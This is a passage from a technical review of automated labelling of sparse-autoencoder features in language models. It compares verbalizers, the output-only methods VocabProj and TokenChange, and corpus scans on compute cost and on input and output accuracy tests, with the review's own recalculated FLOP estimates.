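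The reward may also favour labels that are too narrow. A label scores well if a single text makes the feature fire strongly, even if the label misses most of the contexts where the feature fires. Pepper et al. found extreme cases among their own labels. For one feature, texts written from the label "Windows operating system release history and timeline" made it fire every time, but the label scored zero on detection. A broad label about software and technology scored 0.86 on detection, but no text written from it made the feature fire. He et al. found a related trade-off, in which using ten candidates instead of two raised the generation score but lowered the output test score.

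The paper's example of a successful correction may have this problem. For a Llama feature, GPT-5's label described third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from it produced no activation. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written from it produced an activation of 12.4, more than four times the highest on Neuronpedia. But a feature that fires on "Hates" anywhere would give the same result. The high activation also shows that text written from a good label can activate a feature more strongly than anything cached from the corpus scan.

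The results from He and colleagues are also relevant to the decline that Meng and colleagues found in late layers. In Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer still passed the input test for more than 80% of features at 90% of the model's depth. The models and measures differ, but this suggests that late features can be described if the direction enters the model early enough. Nobody has compared the two systems directly. Meng and colleagues say they couldn't because, as far as they knew, the SAEExplainer checkpoints and data were not public.

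Other researchers train models to answer any question about an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that a wider variety of training tasks steadily improved such models. One of their models identified a secret word that another model had learned to hint at without saying. But general training doesn't seem to be enough for labelling SAE features. Labels from Activation Oracles had a lower generation score than Neuronpedia's default labels in all six layers that He and colleagues tested.

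*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an activation oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which makes oracles hard to evaluate. A decoder direction doesn't come from a particular passage, so this shortcut should matter less for feature labels.

### How far verbalizers escape the corpus

A trained verbalizer can label a new feature without a corpus scan, but the labels it was trained on came from one. SAEVerbalizer and SAEExplainer both learned from Neuronpedia labels. Producing those labels took compute, and the initial training takes more. Features that did not activate in the scan could not contribute training examples.

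SAEExplainer's second stage loses more features. It drops any feature for which none of the six candidates reaches a minimum activation, set separately for each layer. A feature with a very specific trigger is more likely to fail, because one of a few short texts has to match the trigger exactly.

Pepper and colleagues trained adapters to describe vectors without using any SAE labels. To get the vectors, they asked a model to "Tell me about" each of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded its activations and subtracted the average, which gave one vector per topic. For held-out topics, a search using the best adapter's description ranked the right topic first 93.7% of the time. This is encouraging for obscure concepts, although the prompt had named the topic, so the model was certain to be representing it.

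In Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler adapter trained this way also worked on SAE features it had never seen. Texts written from its labels made Llama Scope features fire 39.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% for an untrained model and 36.6% for the existing labels. But in Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of adapter scored 17.1%, well below the untrained model's 28.5%. Training without a corpus scan may be possible, but it doesn't work reliably yet.

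The test sets are a bigger obstacle to conclusions about rare features. Every feature in Meng and colleagues' tests had a Neuronpedia label and recorded passages with a clear pattern. Few features in their manual sample would have qualified, so the 56.1% was measured on unusually clear features. A dead feature can't be included in such a test because it has no reference label.

The main results for all three systems are averages over features, with no breakdown by firing rate. The closest substitute is Meng and colleagues' separate test on features with low index numbers. Their SAEs use Matryoshka training, which prioritizes the first features in the dictionary. Those features are probably more general and more frequent, though Meng and colleagues don't report their firing rates. In the 262,000-feature dictionary, agreement was 80.5% for low-index gold features and 56.1% for gold features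 overall. If low-index features do fire more often, this would suggest that labels get worse as features get rarer. But the smaller dictionary had the reverse pattern, with 56.5% for low-index features and 65.9% overall, so the test doesn't show whether rarity affects label quality.

A verbalizer will also write a fluent label for a direction that has no meaning. Pepper and colleagues injected a vector of zeros, so the model received only the learned constant $\mathbf{b}$. One adapter's label was "references to specific locations and their characteristics", and another's was "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Either could pass for a real feature label, so a verbalizer's labels, like VocabProj's, need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

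## How much compute is saved

Output-only labels seem to take far less computation than labels based on a corpus scan. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated the computation needed to label every MLP neuron in three Gemma 2 models, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For activation-based labels, they assumed a scan of 3.2 million tokens, the same length as Neuronpedia's.

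| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus scan | $3.9\times10^{16}$ | $1.5\times10^{17}$ | $5\times10^{17}$ |
| VocabProj | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $2\times10^{15}$ |
| TokenChange | $9.9\times10^{13}$ | $4.1\times10^{14}$ | $1.3\times10^{15}$ |

In the 2B model, scanning the corpus takes about 140 times as much compute as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as a difference of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude and say it would grow to 7 to 8 orders for a sample as large as the Pile. They expect every method to take roughly ten times as much compute for SAE features as for neurons, which would leave the ratios unchanged.

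Recalculating these figures from the models' dimensions confirms that VocabProj uses much less compute than a scan, though by a smaller factor. But the TokenChange row seems to leave out the number of neurons. With that number included, TokenChange uses more compute than the scan for a whole model.

### Rebuilding the estimates

The scan row uses a rule of thumb of $6N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding matrix. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.02 billion of these, so the scan comes to

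$$3.2\times10^{6} \times 6 \times 2.02\times10^{9} \approx 3.9\times10^{16}$$

The factor of 6 is meant for training. Running the model forwards takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other $4N$ are for computing gradients, which labelling doesn't require. The scan therefore needs about $1.3\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, a third of the published figure.

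VocabProj multiplies a vector of 2,304 numbers by a matrix with 256,000 rows, which takes $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 256{,}000$, or about $1.2\times10^{9}$, FLOPs per neuron. The model has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, or 239,616 neurons in all, so the total is $2.8\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, which matches the published figure. This total includes no training factor, so removing that factor from the scan's estimate cuts VocabProj's advantage from about 140 times to 46 times. The same formula reproduces the published figure for the 9B model but gives $4\times10^{15}$ FLOPs for the 27B model, twice the published value.

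For TokenChange, dividing the published totals by $6N$ gives close to 8,192 tokens in all three models. That would cover only eight clamped runs, since each uses 32 prompts of 32 tokens, or 1,024 tokens. The token count also stays about the same while the number of neurons grows from about 240,000 in the smallest model to 1.7 million in the largest. The row can therefore hardly include a separate run for every neuron, though this is an inference from the totals because Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't give the formula behind them.

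With a separate run for each, the 2B model would have to process

$$239{,}616 \times 1{,}024 \approx 245\text{ million tokens}$$

That is 77 times the length of the scan. At $2N$ per token it takes about $10^{18}$ FLOPs, compared with $1.3\times10^{16}$ for the scan.

### Shared costs and costs per feature

A corpus scan records the activations of every feature at once, so it takes nearly the same compute for one label as for 200,000. TokenChange needs a separate clamped run for each feature, because clamping two at once would mix their effects. Features can share only the normal run. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that their methods need "no more than two inference passes of the model", which is true for a single feature but not for a whole dictionary.

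VocabProj also requires computation for each feature, but projecting one decoder direction takes less than a third of the computation that Gemma 2 2B uses to process a single token of text.

TokenChange takes less compute than a scan of $T$ tokens only when there are fewer than about $T/1{,}024$ features to label. For Neuronpedia's scan, that threshold is 3,125 features. Running TokenChange at three strengths lowers it to about 1,000.

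This count leaves out the unembedding step, which TokenChange needs to get logits but the scan doesn't use. Computing logits at all 1,024 positions would add almost 30% to the compute for each clamped run. But multiplication by $W_U$ is linear, so one can average the normalised vectors over all positions first and multiply only once. This gives the same average change in the logits before Gemma 2 caps them, and adds negligible compute.

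The depth of the feature matters more. Clamping a feature in layer $\ell$ leaves everything before that layer unchanged, so one can save the normal run's activations there and rerun only the later layers. A scan for features in layer $\ell$ can likewise stop at that layer. In a model with $L$ equal layers, the break-even becomes

$$n^* = \frac{T}{1{,}024}\cdot\frac{\ell}{L-\ell}$$

The break-even is about 10,400 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, but only about 740 for layer 5. Clamping therefore saves the least compute in early layers, where TokenChange has the most to add to VocabProj. If one scan has to serve all 26 layers, it can't stop early, and the break-even for layer 20 rises to about 13,500.

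Rarity changes the comparison much more. Clamping takes the same compute however rarely a feature fires, but finding $k$ examples of a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens means scanning about $k/p$ tokens. For a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens, finding 20 examples takes about 200 million tokens, and the break-even for whole runs is 195,000 features. For a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, the scan is 20 billion tokens and the break-even is nearly 20 million features.

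Scanning the entire Pile would cover roughly 300 billion tokens, about 94,000 times as many as Neuronpedia's scan, which accounts for the published claim of savings of 7 to 8 orders of magnitude. With a separate run for every neuron and $2N$ per token, TokenChange would use about 1,200 times less compute than the Pile scan, or 3 orders of magnitude, and VocabProj more than 6 orders of magnitude less. This comparison is extreme, because a feature that needs the whole Pile to yield twenty examples fires only once in 15 billion tokens.

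### The savings in hours and dollars

An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the software achieves 40% of that, the scans would take the following times on one H100:

| Tokens scanned | Feature with about 20 examples | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 1 in 160,000 tokens | $1.3\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, 33 seconds | $1.7\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, 7 minutes |
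| 200 million | 1 in 10 million tokens | $8\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, 34 minutes | $1.0\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, 7 hours |
| 20 billion | 1 in 1 billion tokens | $8\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, 57 hours | $1.0\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, 30 days |

At the same speed, VocabProj would take about 0.7 seconds for all 239,616 neurons in the 2B model. TokenChange would take about a hundredth of a second per feature, or 42 minutes for all the neurons. In the 27B model, clamping one feature would take a little over a tenth of a second.

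In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison for the 2B model, VocabProj saves about half a minute of GPU time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the scans in the table cost between 3 cents and about $2,200. Real scans are slower, especially if the software moves data inefficiently, but a researcher with one GPU can still afford to look for features that fire once in 10 million tokens in a small open model. Cost becomes a serious obstacle for features about a hundred times rarer, or for much larger models.

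A more common obstacle is probably that the corpus contains no text that activates the feature, so a longer scan uses more compute and still finds nothing.

### What the operation counts leave out

The estimates so far cover only the language model, but a scan for SAE features also has to run the encoder. For a dictionary of $m$ features, the encoder takes $2dm$ FLOPs per token. In Gemma 2 2B, the encoder takes as much compute as the model at about 880,000 features. Encoding 16,384 features in each of the 26 layers, or 426,000 in total, increases the scan's compute by about half. With 65,536 features per layer, the scan takes nearly three times as much compute as running the model alone. VocabProj doesn't use the encoder, and TokenChange needs only the part for the clamped feature.

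The scan's results also take up storage. If about 60 features fire on each token and each record takes 8 bytes, one layer produces 1.5 gigabytes for 3.2 million tokens, 96 gigabytes for 200 million and almost 10 terabytes for 20 billion. A pipeline can avoid most of this by keeping a small running sample for each feature and discarding the rest. Saving the residual stream would allow another SAE to be tested later without rerunning the model, but it takes about 15 gigabytes per layer even for 3.2 million tokens.

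#### Explainer models

Every method except the verbalizer needs an explainer model, and running one on a whole dictionary can easily cost more than the scan. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, whose open-source pipeline Paulo and colleagues later published, measured an average of 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per activation-based label. At the prices of the time, labelling a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

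A model with 70 billion parameters, such as the Llama explainer that Paulo and colleagues used, needs about $1.4\times10^{14}$ FLOPs to process those 993 tokens. Labelling about 90 features therefore takes as much computation as the whole 3.2-million-token scan of Gemma 2 2B. Labelling 239,616 neurons takes about 2,600 times as much computation as the scan. EleutherAI measured about 3.1 seconds per label for a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single RTX A6000 GPU. At that rate, making 100,000 labels one after another would take more than three and a half days.

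VocabProj and TokenChange don't reduce the explainer's compute by orders of magnitude. Their prompts contain 100 and 40 vocabulary tokens, respectively, instead of passages, which makes them perhaps half as long with the instructions included. That might halve the compute needed to write a label. When a short scan is enough to find the examples, the whole activation-based pipeline with a large explainer probably uses about twice as much compute as the VocabProj pipeline.

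#### Scoring the labels

Scoring can cost more than labelling. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200 with Llama 3.1 70B. To score 100,000 features on 100 passages each, they estimated these costs:

| Scoring method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one call | $3,600 | $31,500 |
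| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Fuzzing a million features with Llama would thus cost $6,760, or 34 times the stated cost of labelling them. The two figures seem to use different prices per token. At the price implied by the scoring costs, labelling a million features would cost more than $400 for the examples alone. Even then, fuzzing would cost more than ten times as much. EleutherAI's price for fuzzing or detection is much lower, at $125 per million features with GPT-4o mini, but it covers only five passages per feature.

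Paulo and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, which uses a small embedding model to measure how similar the label is to each passage. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

The output test doesn't need activating text, but it takes more compute than an ordinary scoring call in one respect, because the model has to generate the text first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated 12 passages of up to 25 tokens with the target feature clamped, and 12 more with each of two other features clamped. The total is up to 900 tokens, close to the length of a TokenChange run. A judge model then reads all 36 passages.

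#### Training a verbalizer

A verbalizer replaces both the scan and the explainer model. Meng and colleagues' prompt is about 60 tokens long, and the label has at most 15. The 27B model therefore uses roughly $4\times10^{12}$ FLOPs per label, about the same as one TokenChange run in Gemma 2 2B and 35 times less than the 70B explainer uses.

The training itself takes fairly little compute. Meng and colleagues train once on 48,000 short examples. Even if every layer were trainable, this would take about $5\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or less than half an hour at the H100 speed assumed above. In practice, the training needs several GPUs to hold the model and the training data for its parameters, and batches of only four examples would make it slower.

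Meng and colleagues say their filtered labels take a lot of compute to produce. Their judge, a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters, reads a long set of instructions and up to 12 passages for each feature in the first round. Applying it to all 262,000 features in a dictionary would take about $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, several times as much as the training.

With existing Neuronpedia labels, filtering and training would take as much compute as is saved by making about 25,000 new labels without a 70B explainer. Someone who first had to make all 262,000 labels with that explainer would need to label almost 300,000 more features, which is more than another whole dictionary, before saving any compute. A smaller training set would reduce that number considerably. Meng and colleagues got most of the benefit from 1,500 pairs, and since at least 19% of the features in that layer passed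 their filter, about 8,000 initial labels should be enough.

The adapter that translates directions from another language model also takes compute to train. Meng and colleagues train it for 5,000 steps on 8,192 token positions each, or about 41 million positions of ordinary text, which both models have to process at least up to the chosen layers. That is almost 13 times the length of Neuronpedia's scan, so the adapter saves corpus processing only if people reuse it for several dictionaries at the same layer.

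### The cheapest method for different numbers of features

The following table compares the main uses of compute in Gemma 2 2B. The last row covers 16,384 features in each of the 26 layers and includes the compute needed to encode them in the scans. TokenChange uses a full run for each feature, and the explainer column assumes activation-based prompts.

| Labels needed | VocabProj | TokenChange | Scan of 3.2 million tokens | Scan of 200 million tokens | 70B explainer |
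|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2\times10^{9}$ | $8\times10^{12}$ | $1.3\times10^{16}$ | $8\times10^{17}$ | $1.4\times10^{14}$ |
| 3,000 | $3.5\times10^{12}$ | $1.2\times10^{16}$ | $1.3\times10^{16}$ | $8\times10^{17}$ | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| 426,000 | $5\times10^{14}$ | $1.8\times10^{18}$ | $1.9\times10^{16}$ | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | $6\times10^{19}$ |

For one feature, VocabProj takes the least compute before the explainer model runs, but TokenChange takes so little that compute is no reason to choose between them. Either takes far less than the explainer model uses to read the resulting list. If someone has already trained a verbalizer for that layer, using it takes less compute than either method plus the explainer.

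For a few thousand features, TokenChange takes about as much compute as a short scan. If the features fire often enough for a short scan to find examples, the choice between the two methods should depend on the kind of label one wants. If the features fire only once in 10 million tokens, clamping 3,000 of them takes about 1/65 of the compute of the scan needed to find examples.

For a whole dictionary, VocabProj uses by far the least compute, and a short scan uses much less than clamping every feature. Even the 200-million-token scan uses somewhat less than TokenChange, though rerunning only the later layers would make TokenChange roughly equal to it. The sensible order is to run VocabProj on everything, scan a few million tokens, and clamp only the features that still lack examples.

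Scanning a second corpus before clamping may be worthwhile. In the 131,000-feature SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, roughly 20,000 features never fired on RedPajama-v2, and clamping them all would take 20 million tokens. Scanning 10 million tokens of the Pile first, then clamping only the 1,300 or so features that don't fire there either, would take about 11 million. Some features that fire on the Pile would still have too few examples to label, and clamping those as well would reduce the saving.

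## How output-only labels compare with activation-based labels

Most of the evidence on how accurate these labels are comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who labelled the same features with VocabProj, TokenChange and the activation-based method. They tested whether each label describes what makes the feature fire (the input test) and whether it describes what the feature does to the model's text (the output test).

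The researchers sampled 40 features per layer from each SAE, giving 4,160 in Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 in GPT-2 small. Some of these SAEs were trained on the residual stream and others on MLP outputs. Their dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to 128,000 features. The researchers also tested 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

GPT-4o mini wrote the output-only labels. The activation-based labels for SAE features came from Neuronpedia, whose explainer model reads only five passages per feature. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues regenerated 1,080 of these labels, 48% passed the input test, compared with 46% of Neuronpedia's, so the published labels fairly represent that pipeline. But better activation-based labels exist, such as those GPT-5 wrote for the SAEExplainer experiments. A stronger pipeline would therefore probably widen the gap between activation-based and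 output-only labels on the input test.

### How the input test works

Given a label, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should have nothing to do with the label. The prompt specifies literal examples that include the label's own words. The language model being studied then processes each sentence, and the test records the feature's highest activation on any token. The label passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the unrelated five.

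If the feature stays silent on all ten sentences, both averages are zero and the label fails. A useless label therefore passes less than half the time, and how much less depends on how often the feature fires. Suppose the sentences have 20 tokens each, or 200 in all, and the feature fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens. When it fires at all, a useless label has an even chance of having the higher average on the right side, so

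$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1-(1-p)^{200}}{2}$$

This gives 43% for a feature that fires on one token in 100, 9% for one in 1,000 and 1% for one in 10,000. Llama neurons are different because they have a non-zero value on almost every token. Ties are therefore rare, and a useless label should pass about 50% of the time.

The test is lenient in other ways. A label can pass if only one of its five sentences activates the feature, as long as the feature doesn't fire on the unrelated sentences. Because those sentences are completely unrelated to the label, the test hardly penalises a label for being too broad. The label "the word 'stop'" could therefore pass even if the feature fires only on "don't stop".

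### What the labels reveal about inputs

These are the percentages of labels that passed, averaged over layers. The 95% margins are between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

| Features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
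| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 |

Activation-based labels did best in every row. On the MLP SAEs, they beat both output-only methods by 28 to 36 points. VocabProj's 6.3% on GPT-2's MLP features could be chance, since a useless label would score about 9% on features that fire once in a thousand tokens. The scores for neurons are much higher, but chance for neurons is about 50%.

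Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-only methods often do only slightly worse on the input side. As an example, they cite Gemma's residual-stream features, where labels written from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists together score 3.5 points below activation-based labels. That is the smallest of the seven gaps for this combination, and the others range from 9.4 to 33.8 points.

Someone who wants a feature that detects a concept can therefore use output-only labels to find candidates that still need testing. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, about half of these labels pass a lenient test, but in the MLP SAEs of Gemma and Llama only a fifth to a quarter do. Someone who already has a concept in mind can also find features without labels, by running a few texts about the concept through the model and seeing which features fire.

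### How the output test works

In the output test, the language model continues three openings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", with the feature clamped at each of four values. This gives 12 texts of up to 25 tokens. The researchers choose the values to shift the model's predictions by a set amount. They produce two more sets in the same way, one for each of two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and all three sets, and has to pick the set that fits the label.

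A useless label leads to the right set a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $r$ of labels and guesses on the rest, the expected score is $s = r + (1-r)/3$, so

$$r = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

A score of 50% then means that the judge recognised the feature's effect in only a quarter of cases.

Two of the four clamp values are negative, so half of the texts in each set come from steering the model away from what the feature promotes. For a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the positive values produced texts about contagion, an opioid crisis and worms in a barn. The negative values produced texts about film releases and software instructions, and one that kept repeating "I don't know".

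This probably makes the test harder for a correct label, since half the text may be unrelated to it. A backwards label could also pass, because a VocabProj label can name a concept that the feature suppresses. The negatively clamped texts may mention that concept often, so the judge could still pick the right set. But anyone who amplified the feature to get more of the concept would get less of it.

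The random decoys also make the choice fairly easy. A label about epidemics only has to fit its own set better than two unrelated ones, and the test doesn't check whether the label would distinguish the feature from a related one about, say, famine.

### What the labels reveal about effects

These are the percentages of labels for which the judge picked the right set. The margins are between 1.9 and 2.9 points.

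| Features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

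On this test, VocabProj is clearly ahead of activation-based labels for Gemma's residual stream and for the Llama neurons, and only just ahead for GPT-2's MLP features. It is clearly behind for Llama's residual stream, by 7.6 points, and there is no clear difference in the other three rows. With these margins, a difference of less than 3 or 4 points could easily be chance, although the true threshold may be somewhat different because this treats the scores as independent and the methods labelled the same features. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, that VocabProj and TokenChange "consistently outperform" activation-based labels.

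TokenChange does better. Its labels clearly outperform activation-based labels for both kinds of Gemma feature and for the Llama neurons, and perform about as well elsewhere. The test favours TokenChange, though, because both involve clamping the feature and examining what the model predicts.

TokenChange beats VocabProj most clearly on Llama's residual stream, by nearly 8 points. This is probably because VocabProj skips the later layers and produces few coherent token lists in this model's middle layers.

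In all seven groups, TokenChange labels are about as good as activation-based labels, or better, for steering a model. But for ordinary features in Llama's residual stream, the existing Neuronpedia labels work just as well.

The scores are low in absolute terms. After correcting for guessing, the judge recognised the effect from a VocabProj label for 35% of Gemma's residual-stream features, compared with 24% from an activation-based label. For Gemma's MLP features, the share was 10% with TokenChange, and the activation-based score couldn't be distinguished from chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer with. If so, the low MLP scores partly reflect weak or diffuse effects that no label could describe well. The researchers also acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy and that their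 methods are sensitive to the wording of the explainer model's prompt.

### Combining both kinds of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods in two ways. In the first, they gave the explainer model the activating sentences and the token lists in one prompt, under separate headings for input and output, and it wrote one or two sentences about what triggers the feature and what the feature does. In the second, they joined the three finished labels. They also had a language model summarise the three labels, which did worse in every case.

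The table gives input and output scores for both ways, along with labels written from the two token lists alone.

| Features | Token lists only: input / output | One prompt: input / output | Joined labels: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 53.1 / 63.0 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 24.3 / 46.6 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 20.9 / 67.4 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
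| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 22.6 / 50.7 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 29.2 / 44.2 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 7.1 / 40.9 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 72.4 / 44.3 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

Putting everything in one prompt raised the input score above that of the activation-based label for every SAE, by between 5 and 16 points. Although the token lists are evidence about outputs, they may help the explainer model identify a theme in the inputs that five sentences leave unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that longer descriptions give the sentence writer more words to use, so at least one is more likely to make the feature fire. If so, some of the gain comes from the test being lenient.

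Joining the labels gave the highest output scores for Gemma and Llama SAEs, although the gain over the best single method was about 10 points in Gemma and only 2 or 3 in Llama. But it lowered scores on the input test. The activation-based label for Gemma's MLP features scored 50.4% by itself but 31.6% with the two output-only labels attached, and scores also fell for the MLP features of Llama and GPT-2. Presumably the sentence writer based some of its five sentences on the output descriptions, and those sentences didn't make the feature fire. It seems better to store the two descriptions separately, as "fires on" and "promotes", so that someone searching for a detector can ignore the second.

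For rare features, the most important combination is VocabProj with TokenChange, which needs no activating text. In Gemma, giving the explainer model both token lists raised the output score by about 6 points over the better of the two methods. In Llama, the combined score fell between those of the two methods, so TokenChange alone was the better choice. Adding VocabProj's list raised the input score by at most 4 points over the better single method in any model.

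### How often the two kinds of label agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared pairs of labels by hand for 100 features from the smaller Gemma dictionaries, half from the residual stream and half from MLPs. They considered only descriptions that passed both tests, so the comparison provides little evidence about labels that were wrong.

- In 41% of pairs, the activation-based and VocabProj labels were similar. For one feature, both described horror, drama and other genres of storytelling.
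- In 23%, they described different sides of the feature that fitted together, like the feature that fires on events and promotes words for when they happen.
- In another 23%, they judged the VocabProj label to be a more general version of the other.
- In the remaining 13%, they saw no clear relation.

The categories are loose. One example in the third group has the activation-based label "Information related to bird species and wildlife activities" and a VocabProj label about birdwatching and ornithology. It is hard to see why the VocabProj label counts as more general.

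*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found less agreement between the input and output sides. The researchers built an agent called DAFI that writes separate descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs, tests them, and revises them for up to ten rounds. Of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 215 ended up with input and output descriptions that both passed the agent's tests. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these 215 features, and different but related concepts for 64%. For the other 7%, the evidence showed no connection.

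A feature in layer 12, for example, fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another fires on currency terms and promotes words like "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". One of the unrelated cases is a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

Someone looking for a tourism detector would probably overlook the first of these features, because its output-only label would be about islands and seaside towns. In the currency case, someone who trusted the activation-based label and amplified the feature to get text about exchange rates might get text about various countries instead.

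The exact percentages depend heavily on what counts as a different concept. Liu and colleagues classify a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as a shift between concepts, but another reader might well call it the same concept. Two researchers who independently classified 40 features chose the same category for 70% of them.

### Human ratings

Language models wrote the test sentences and judged the generated text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran two checks with people. In the first, six graduate students rated labels for 100 random SAE features from Gemma 2 2B on how faithfully they described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output. The ranking was the same as in the automatic tests. Activation-based labels beat VocabProj labels on inputs but lost to them on outputs, and labels written from all the evidence in one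 prompt did best on both.

VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than expected from the automatic test. The researchers say this is because people find it hard to notice subtle changes spread over many short texts. They also note that the input ratings may be too high for activation-based labels, because the raters compared each label with the same data the explainer model had used to write it.

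The second check compared the language-model judge with three graduate students, who took the output test on 100 features from Gemma and Llama, using VocabProj labels. A statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators supported the replacement (p = 0.03), and the model did better at the task than the students. A poor judge is therefore unlikely to explain the low output scores. The check doesn't address weaknesses in the test's design, such as the easy decoys and the negatively clamped texts, because the students took the same test.

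### Independent evaluations

Liu and colleagues also provide an outside test of TokenChange, on 100 Gemma 2 2B features spread evenly over five layers. Their output score doesn't use generated text. It measures how well a label accounts for the tokens whose logits change when the feature is amplified. They take up to 30 tokens that rise most ($T^+$) and up to 30 that fall most ($T^-$), and a judge model marks the ones that match the label. If $a_v$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_v$ is the change in the token's logit, the score is

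$$S = \frac{\sum_{v\in T^+} a_v\,\Delta_v \;-\; \sum_{v\in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta_v}$$

Suppose three tokens rise by 3, 2 and 1, and the label matches the first two as well as a token that falls by 1. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A label that matches nothing scores zero. A label that names what the feature suppresses gets a negative score, so this measure detects backwards labels that the other output test can miss.

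TokenChange labels averaged 0.278, below the pass mark of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues set. The average was 0.108 in layer 0, 0.270 in layer 6, 0.194 in layer 12, 0.355 in layer 18 and 0.461 in layer 24. DAFI's labels averaged 0.667 overall and above 0.6 in every layer.

The gap between the two methods is less informative than it looks, because DAFI uses this same score as feedback to revise its labels. DAFI also used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, compared with 4,840 for TokenChange. Claude Code, a general coding agent that could check its labels against the same score, reached 0.548 on 25 features with no budget limit, using more than 13 million tokens per feature.

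TokenChange's low scores in early layers are more surprising, because the method runs all the later layers and might be expected to handle early features much better than VocabProj does. The shortfall is probably partly because early features have different effects in their usual contexts. TokenChange clamps the feature on random text, whereas Liu and colleagues amplify it in passages where it already fires, normally at the token where it is most active. These scores can't be compared with TokenChange's 54.9% on the other output test, because the two tests measure different things.

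The same study tried describing inputs without scanning a corpus. It ran each vocabulary token through the model, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and recorded which ones made the feature fire. Its input score is stricter than the one used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues because it also requires the feature to stay inactive on closely related text outside the label's scope. Initial descriptions based on the single-token evidence scored 72.7%, compared with 82.1% for those based on Neuronpedia's passages. After revision, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. The vocabulary and follow-up texts came to 0.59 million tokens per feature, compared with 4.72 million for the corpus scan. Nobody has tested VocabProj labels this way, but these results suggest that someone who needs a detector should look for triggers directly instead of inferring them from a feature's outputs.

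#### Input scores can penalise output labels

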